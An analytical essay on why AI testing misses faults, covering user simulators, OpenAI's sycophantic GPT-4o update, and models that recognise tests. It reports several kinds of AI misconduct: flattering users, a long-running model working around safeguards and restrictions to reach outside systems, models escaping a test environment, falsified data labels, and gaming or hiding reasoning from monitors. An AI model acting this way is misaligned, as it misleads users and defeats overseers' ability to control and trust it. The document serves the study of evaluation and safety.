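The researchers then selected 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer to tasks where it always did. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%. Although the overall averages were close, the success rates at each level differed by an average of 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On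 tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times in simulation, and a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing all five times. Some tasks in the hardest group were therefore probably easier than they seemed, and would have produced a few successes if rerun with the same simulator. The drop on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, though there were only three of them.

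The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates for these two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between younger participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and could have been due to chance.

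### Convincing users and accurate forecasts

By 2026 researchers had built simulators that people could not reliably tell from real users. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators guessed correctly 51.6% of the time, close to chance. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), Chopra, Ghate and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions to make simulated customers more human and more varied. These customers might give one detail at a time or push back when the agent made a mistake. Annotators judged 80.4% of them to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of τ-bench's usual simulated customers.

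These simulated customers may be useful for training. Chopra and colleagues trained one agent partly on conversations with them and another only on conversations with the usual simulator. In 239 live chats with people, the first agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the second 29.5%. If each agent had about half of the chats, a simple 95% interval for the first agent's advantage runs from −5 to 19 percentage points. The researchers' own analysis, which accounts for the task, shows a clearer advantage. The first agent also took unwanted actions in fewer chats, 10.2% compared with 18.6%.

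Simulated customers that seemed more human did not predict an agent's success rate more accurately. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows the error in the simulated success rate, in percentage points, when each of three language models played the customer.

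| Simulator | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions only | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| Chopra and colleagues' method | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

RealUserSim bases its simulated users on real conversations. CUE, Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, converts a real user's conversation into numbers that represent the user's behaviour and style, then turns those numbers into written instructions for the simulator. CUE was clearly better than the usual instructions only with Gemini. Chopra and colleagues' simulated customers were the most natural by one of the study's measures, but they had at least twice the error of the usual simulated customers with GPT and Llama.

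The simulated rate must have been about 16%, far below the true rate of 61%, because an error of 45 points in the other direction would put it above 100%. The usual simulators in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study mostly made the agent's job too easy, but adding difficult behaviour can overcorrect. A simulated customer who refuses to give an order number may make a task impossible, while a real one would probably relent. With Gemini, the share of failures caused by the customer differed from the share with real customers by 67 points for Chopra and colleagues' method and by 6 for CUE.

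Kantharuban and Mueller tested only one agent, so they could not show whether any of these simulators would rank several agents correctly. CUE's instructions also came from the human conversations whose outcomes it was meant to reproduce. A developer would need to predict how new users will behave, which is harder.

### Checking a simulator with planted faults

Developers who choose a simulator by its quality score may miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work, in simulated users who worked with an agent on tasks such as building a web app. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the ten. None detected when the user favoured a particular agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores were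 even higher for users who approved broken work than for normal ones.

The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed them with such faults in mind. Of the six simulators they tested, none did best on every measure. The simulator whose ranking of agents came closest to the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Like the paired trials that correct a robot arm's simulated success rate, this method is weak if the paired sample does not represent the field. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the average simulated success rate of 50% was almost correct for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer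 who recruited only speakers of Standard American English would have left the rate unchanged.

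## What testing missed in two OpenAI models

A trial with real users avoids the errors of simulated users but can still miss a serious fault. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of its users. They liked it, so the company released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. A year later OpenAI had a different problem with a model that only its own staff were using. It could work on a task for much longer than its predecessors, but OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks.

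### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). In one example, a user mockingly asked the new GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

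OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

The update had been through four kinds of checks.

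| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Trial with some users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
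| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |

No test in this process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of its release checks. The omission was avoidable, because OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

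The published accounts differ on how clear the expert testers' warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. Either way, OpenAI knew some of its experts were uneasy but released the update because the user trial was favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

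### Why the user trial was favourable

The trial may have accurately predicted that users would prefer the new version. The complaints after release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may still have liked it. If so, the ranking claim was correct, and the mistake was treating it as evidence for an absence claim, that the update had no serious fault.

The way OpenAI trained the model also made a good result in the user trial likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was not an independent check. A habit that wins users' approval without helping them would score well in both training and the trial.

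People can also prefer a model that is bad for them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a trial that measured only trust and willingness to return would have favoured it.

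An average can also hide severe harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the update harmed all seven and they all rated it badly, the approval rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. Among 500 million users, the same share would be 350,000 people.

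A rating records a reaction to one reply, so it can miss any harm that flattery does over weeks. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What OpenAI changed

Restoring the previous version did not remove the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because an even older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT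 in February 2026.

OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and give direct feedback.

User trials can detect sycophancy if someone measures it. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry in a benchmark tracker, reports that in early trials of GPT-5, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April trial might have exposed the fault if OpenAI had graded a sample of replies for flattery as well as counting how many people liked them.

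### How researchers test for sycophancy in 2026

Researchers now use several tests, each for a different form of the behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the first three in this table, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the fourth.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| SycEval | How often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects |
| Perez and colleagues' test | How often it agrees with the user's stated opinion |
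| ELEPHANT | Whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise |
| SYCON Bench | How soon and how often it changes its position under continued pressure |

SycEval would be of little use for a case like the cereal café, because it needs questions with a correct answer. ELEPHANT tests for something closer to what went wrong in April 2025. Language models do much of the grading in these tests, so the results also depend on what the grading model classifies as flattery.

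People may also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked 877 people to rate conversations between chatbots and users. It found three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. But it warns that the warmth people want from a chatbot may be part of what makes it sycophantic. A model could therefore score low because it is honest or just because it lacks warmth.

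Better tests have not solved the problem. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

A test that grades one reply at a time would also miss failures that emerge over many replies. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and a psychiatrist who tested GPT-5 found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

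### A model that kept trying

The main difficulty with the model OpenAI used internally in 2026 was the length of its runs. OpenAI had designed the general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff began to use it under monitoring.

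This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the contest's instructions said to post them publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after about an hour, got past restrictions meant to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

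In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, the model worked around it. It described its intention in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. Anyone who read the whole record could have recognised the problem, but the safeguards mostly checked one action at a time.

### Why short tests say little about long tasks

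A longer task gives an agent more chances to do something unwanted. If an agent completes 300 test tasks of 50 steps each without an unwanted action, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk at about 1% per task. A real task of 5,000 steps is as long as 100 of these test tasks, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, which makes the clean test record very weak evidence about tasks of that length.

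That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent may follow a restriction closely at first and lose track of it thousands of steps later. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter.

| Steps in the task | Risk stays at 1 in 10,000 per step | Risk rises to 1 in 1,000 after step 1,000 |
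|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 98% |

Running more 50-step tests could not distinguish the two columns, because each test ends before the risk rises. This is a gap in coverage, like the untested ice in the opening section. Persistence widens the gap, because tests of an agent that stops at the first obstacle don't show what it would do on its tenth attempt to get past one.

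Acceptable steps can also add up to an unacceptable outcome. An office assistant may have permission to open customers' files and to send emails, but not to email a customer's file to a stranger. A test that grades each action separately would pass both steps. To detect the problem, the tester has to run the test long enough for the sequence to finish and grade the sequence as a whole.

### Evaluations built from incidents

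After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and built a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

OpenAI also turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. Failures from the field are useful for this because the tester knows the situation can occur and has a realistic example of the length and sequence of actions involved. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Behaviour in real use is the right thing to check, but OpenAI published no figures and changed the monitoring at about the same time.

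Such tests include only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed. They also don't measure how often those failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI tests chatbots this way with long conversations, inserting bad replies from earlier models and checking how the new model continues. When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI described these conversations as closer to a "worst case" and used measurements from live traffic to find out how common each problem was. With GPT-5.5 Instant, it similarly warned that error rates on test cases built around earlier models' weak replies do not represent average use.

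Training can also make the tests less informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. A developer could reduce this risk by using some incidents only for testing.

### The replay and the return to limited use

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. This resembles the company's deployment simulation for chatbots, except that OpenAI chose these tasks because they had gone wrong. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

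The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, partly because its choices are random and partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct each task exactly. A fall in the number of unwanted actions would therefore have been weak evidence. The share of these actions that the monitor caught is more informative, but OpenAI reports neither that share nor the number of tasks.

The judgement of severity is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. Little or no damage resulted, but an estimate of what the model might do next time should take into account the attempts as well as the damage.

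OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, in July 2026, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. An outsider cannot use this to set an upper limit on the risk without knowing how many long sessions took place in those weeks.

### A warning that lost and a warning that never came

The two failures call for different remedies. Expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI needed a rule that allowed such doubts to stop a release, as well as a measure of sycophancy. More tests of the kinds that had already given good results would probably have strengthened the case for release. For the long-running model, OpenAI needed longer tests. A stricter release rule would not have helped, because the existing tests had produced no warning.

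OpenAI could not have predicted the particular incidents, but it knew before anyone used the model that the model was built for long tasks. Comparing the length of the test tasks with the length of the intended ones would have shown that the test tasks were shorter. Testers can easily make the same comparison for any agent without knowing what the agent will do wrong.

Both models also went through a limited release. The GPT-4o trial had real users on the real product, but it missed the fault because it mainly recorded whether they liked the model. The staff trial of the long-running model exposed its faults because people monitored what it did. A limited release, like the staged deployment of driverless cars, can reveal only the kinds of failure that someone is looking for or happens to notice.

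### Whether internal use is already deployment

OpenAI concluded from the second episode that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers should follow testing with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause it or roll it back. The company has kept to this approach. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring of internal use and adversarial audits, and the limits of each.

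The objection is that staff use is already deployment, so it can't count as pre-deployment testing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call it internal deployment and consider it a key source of risk, because AI companies will be the first to use the most advanced systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Outside evaluators who see only the final version would arrive too late, so Apollo wants them to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

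The contest incident supports the objection. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public post, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by another company's model. This caused no harm, but it shows that limiting the number of users does not limit how far an agent's actions reach. A more serious case followed in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were still being tested, so even the testing affected outsiders.

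OpenAI is right that some faults will appear only in use, and the objection includes no other way to find them all. But its description of staff use is correct. For an agent that can act on other computers, internal use should have its own entry requirements, and "limited" should describe what the agent can reach as well as how many people can start it.

OpenAI has moved in this direction. In August it acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement-learning run continue without structured safety documentation. By November its *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

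Even with earlier checks, developers still face the problem that caught OpenAI off guard. They have no direct evidence of how a new kind of model behaves on long runs until its first long run. The restrictions on that run therefore have to be strong enough for a model whose persistence nobody has yet measured.

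## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions only while the test was running. A language model's test results could mislead in the same way even if nobody programmed it to treat tests differently, because models can often tell a test from real use and may have learned in training to behave differently in each.

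### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In early 2013, researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel vehicles, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW SUV. They began on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?* reports that the cars emitted almost nothing in this test. The team then drove them up a mountain, through San Diego and on the freeways around Los Angeles.

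On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today (2015). The researchers first suspected their instruments, so they recalibrated them and kept driving. The BMW stayed within the standard, which suggested that neither the instruments nor the driving explained the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

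Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* describes how Volkswagen's software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the usual pattern of a laboratory test, the software cut emissions. Volkswagen disputed the road-test results in 2014 and carried out a voluntary recall that did not fix the problem.

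More laboratory tests of the same kind could not have exposed the software, because each would have reproduced the pattern the software used to detect a test. If 300 of these cars had all passed the standard test, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%. That limit would be correct for the laboratory, but nearly every car might still fail on the road.

A laboratory test could expose the software if it departed from the test pattern the software recognised. According to Driving Line, California's regulators manipulated the cars' control systems so that the cars behaved on the rollers as if they were on the road. The cars then emitted less when cold than when warm, the opposite of what a diesel normally does. ICCT (2021), from the organisation that commissioned the West Virginia study, lists other ways to look for such software. Testers can drive the official test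 cycle on a track, or repeat it in the laboratory with the air conditioning on or with a different warm-up.

Poor road results do not prove that a car recognises the test. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, the University of Michigan reports. Some of these cars may have had a similar switch, but others may have emitted more because the road driving was more demanding than the test. Driving the official cycle on a track helps to separate the two explanations, because it keeps the speeds the same but removes the signs of a laboratory.

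### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

Volkswagen's software both detected the test and changed the car's behaviour. In a language model, the two don't always occur together. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, yet never consider the question during a task. It may write in its reasoning that it is probably being tested and then carry on as usual, or it may change its behaviour without mentioning the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

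*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how well models can detect tests. Models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models did clearly better than chance, though not as well as people.

Williams and colleagues later applied the same method to GPT-5.2. They collected its real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and its runs on conventional tests of alignment, coding, mathematics and question answering. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

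| | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labelled the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Model wrote that it was being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

All three rates for the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of replays as tests.

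The detector relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, where a maths problem can look much like one from a benchmark.

These detection rates do not show how often GPT-5.2 thought about testing while it worked, because the detector had the finished transcript and a direct question, which a model in the middle of a task does not have. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in at most 26.8% of runs, although the detector recognised nearly all of those runs as tests.

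Detection could still matter if a model acted on its guesses about whether it was being tested. For example, a model that guesses as accurately as the detector might misbehave in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests.

| Setting | Share taken to be real | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 94.6% | 9.5% |
| Replay | at least 86% | at least 8.6% |
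| Conventional tests | at most 1.1% | at most 0.11% |

The conventional tests would understate the real rate by a factor of at least 86, while the replay would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.1. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves like this.

### Experiments that change what a model believes

The simplest way to look for an effect on behaviour is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. *SayDo* (2026) does this for language models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

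This comparison cannot establish that suspicion made the models more careful, because a blatantly dangerous task might cause both suspicion and caution. The effect on the average result also depends on how often a model is suspicious. *SayDo* found signs of suspicion in only 6% of the episodes in which models kept receiving new information and choosing new actions. If that share applied to DeepSeek, its overall unsafe rate would be:

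0.06 × 24% + 0.94 × 39% = 38.1%

That is almost the same as 39%. If the model suspected a test every time and suspicion caused the lower rate, the measured figure would be 24%, too low by a factor of 1.6.

To find out whether awareness of being tested causes the difference, researchers have to change that awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI did so in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They added or removed statements about being tested in models' written reasoning, then counted covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested and more when they did not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this result as evidence that reasoning about being tested changes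 the rate of covert actions.

In another method, called steering, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that differs between tests and real use, then add or subtract it while the model is running. This changes how the model interprets the test without changing the test itself, much as California's regulators did with the Volkswagens.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that Anthropic used steering in 2025 and found that safety-related behaviour changed along with awareness. In one steering experiment, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, spoken awareness of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. An increase of that size would not change most rankings, but it would refute a claim that the behaviour never occurs.

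Other results are weaker or less consistent. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the effects of steering varied in size and direction across models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity, but a model could make this distinction without acting on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom (2026) that verbalised awareness of being tested often goes with safer behaviour, but this is only a correlation.

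Part of the inconsistency may come from what a model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered Qwen3-32B on 55 safety prompts that had made it especially likely to mention testing. The model was more likely to comply in runs where it thought the user was testing its abilities than in runs where it thought the user was testing its safety. A harmful request can look like a challenge to show skill, so awareness of being tested could make one model refuse and another help.

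*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out that, in steering experiments, the pattern researchers subtract may overlap with the one that produces refusals. If so, subtracting it could make the model less safe by weakening its tendency to refuse, even if its awareness of the test made no difference. Researchers could check for this by applying the same steering to requests that the model already takes to be real, where any drop in refusals would be hard to attribute to test awareness.

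### What developers and evaluators have reported

In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange, according to Fortune (2025). It once told testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic said this did not undermine its conclusion that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being tested, Longterm Wiki reports.

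Apollo had similar doubts about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, the model wrote that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed awareness of being tested and testing lasted only three days.

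The runs in which Astra said it was being tested probably cannot explain so large an improvement by themselves. Suppose Astra recognised the labelling task as a test in half of the runs and did all its falsifying in the other half. Its falsification rate in that other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundred times lower than Sol's 36%. Test awareness could explain the low rate only if Astra also recognised the test in most of the runs where it didn't say so.

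OpenAI ran a similar check on its replays of coding tasks, where Astra had received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem related to test awareness when it gave Astra a difficult simulated cybersecurity challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

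Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded they were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then overstepped their limits. A model that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

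OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests.

### Whether awareness undermines a good score

Mowshowitz considers these results bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a new model that only matches the old one's scores is probably less well aligned. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future versions of Astra will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

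The argument has some force, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test will both pass. If both recognise every test, more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them, just as more runs on the rollers could not have distinguished a clean car from a Volkswagen that cut its emissions only during tests.

However, a model that recognises a contrived scenario may not behave any differently. *SayDo* concludes that awareness did not systematically influence outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

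OpenAI's honeypot test gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning sometimes discussed how the trap worked, yet Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never attacked it. Its reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the assigned problem was deliberately impossible, which would not obviously give it a reason to avoid the forbidden target.

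OpenAI also says that metagaming is not harmful in itself, though a model has to be able to reason about oversight before it can evade it. The company therefore reports separately on what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result's meaning. A monitor judges whether this has happened from the model's written reasoning. Its judgement does not show that the reasoning changed what the model did, because a model may mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

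*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it realises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Its score can therefore be too high or too low, so a tester cannot assume that real behaviour is worse than the score and subtract a margin. Testers have to determine the size and direction of the correction through experiments on the model in question, and results so far differ too much between models to give a general figure.

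### Why silence does not show unawareness

A model does not have to write down everything that affects its behaviour, so recognising a test may change how it acts even if it never mentions testing.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes work with a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it thinks it is being tested and to leave them out in real use. The hints show what the model has concluded even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test, and the researchers found cases where it added them without mentioning one. Because the model was trained to have this habit, these cases show that a model can recognise a test without saying so, but not how often ordinary models do.

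Recent models may also leave less evidence in their reasoning that they have recognised a test. Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. In one test, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately after learning that a monitor would read it. Recognising an exam-style prompt is simple enough that a capable model could probably do it without writing anything. OpenAI tracks oversight gaming during training, partly because models may stop writing such thoughts down.

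A fall in how often models say they are being tested is hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that Sol might be less aware of being tested, or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators". The 16% figure is itself uncertain, because OpenAI later wrote in its report on Astra that Apollo had no access to Sol's written reasoning.

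Missing reasoning also makes it hard to compare models from different companies. *SayDo* found no sign that Claude Fable 5.2 was aware of being tested, but only summaries of its reasoning were available. The GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to support any firm conclusion. Most of the recorded cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which may be more aware than the others or may just have shown more of its reasoning.

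Researchers can look for unspoken awareness with a probe, a simple program trained to distinguish tests from real use based on a model's internal activity. But a probe may detect only that a prompt looks like a test. It cannot show by itself that the model draws any conclusion from this, so researchers have to change that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### What realistic prompts can and cannot repair

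Exam-style questions and files called solution.py can give a test away, but testers can remove these cues by using requests that real users have sent. The replays of GPT-5.2's conversations show that this works well for ordinary chats. Replays also accurately predicted how often GPT-5.4 would remark on being tested. They predicted 2.7 remarks per 100,000 replies, and Williams and colleagues found 2.2 in real use. The rate for the previous model was 10.3.

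Real prompts alone do not prevent an agent that uses tools from recognising a test. Astra's coding tasks all came from real work, yet both Astra and Sol showed awareness of being tested more often in the replays than the mix of models that had originally done the tasks. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves, but the simulated tool results may also have given them clues, since a small inconsistency in one of hundreds of results could be enough to reveal the test.

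The most serious situations are the hardest to make realistic. Ordinary records contain few or no cases in which a model could escape its controls or sabotage a research project unnoticed, so testers have to invent them. An unusually good opportunity to do serious harm gives a model reason to suspect a test, however natural the wording. Testers can make the opportunity less obvious, but then a model may behave well only because it didn't notice the opportunity.

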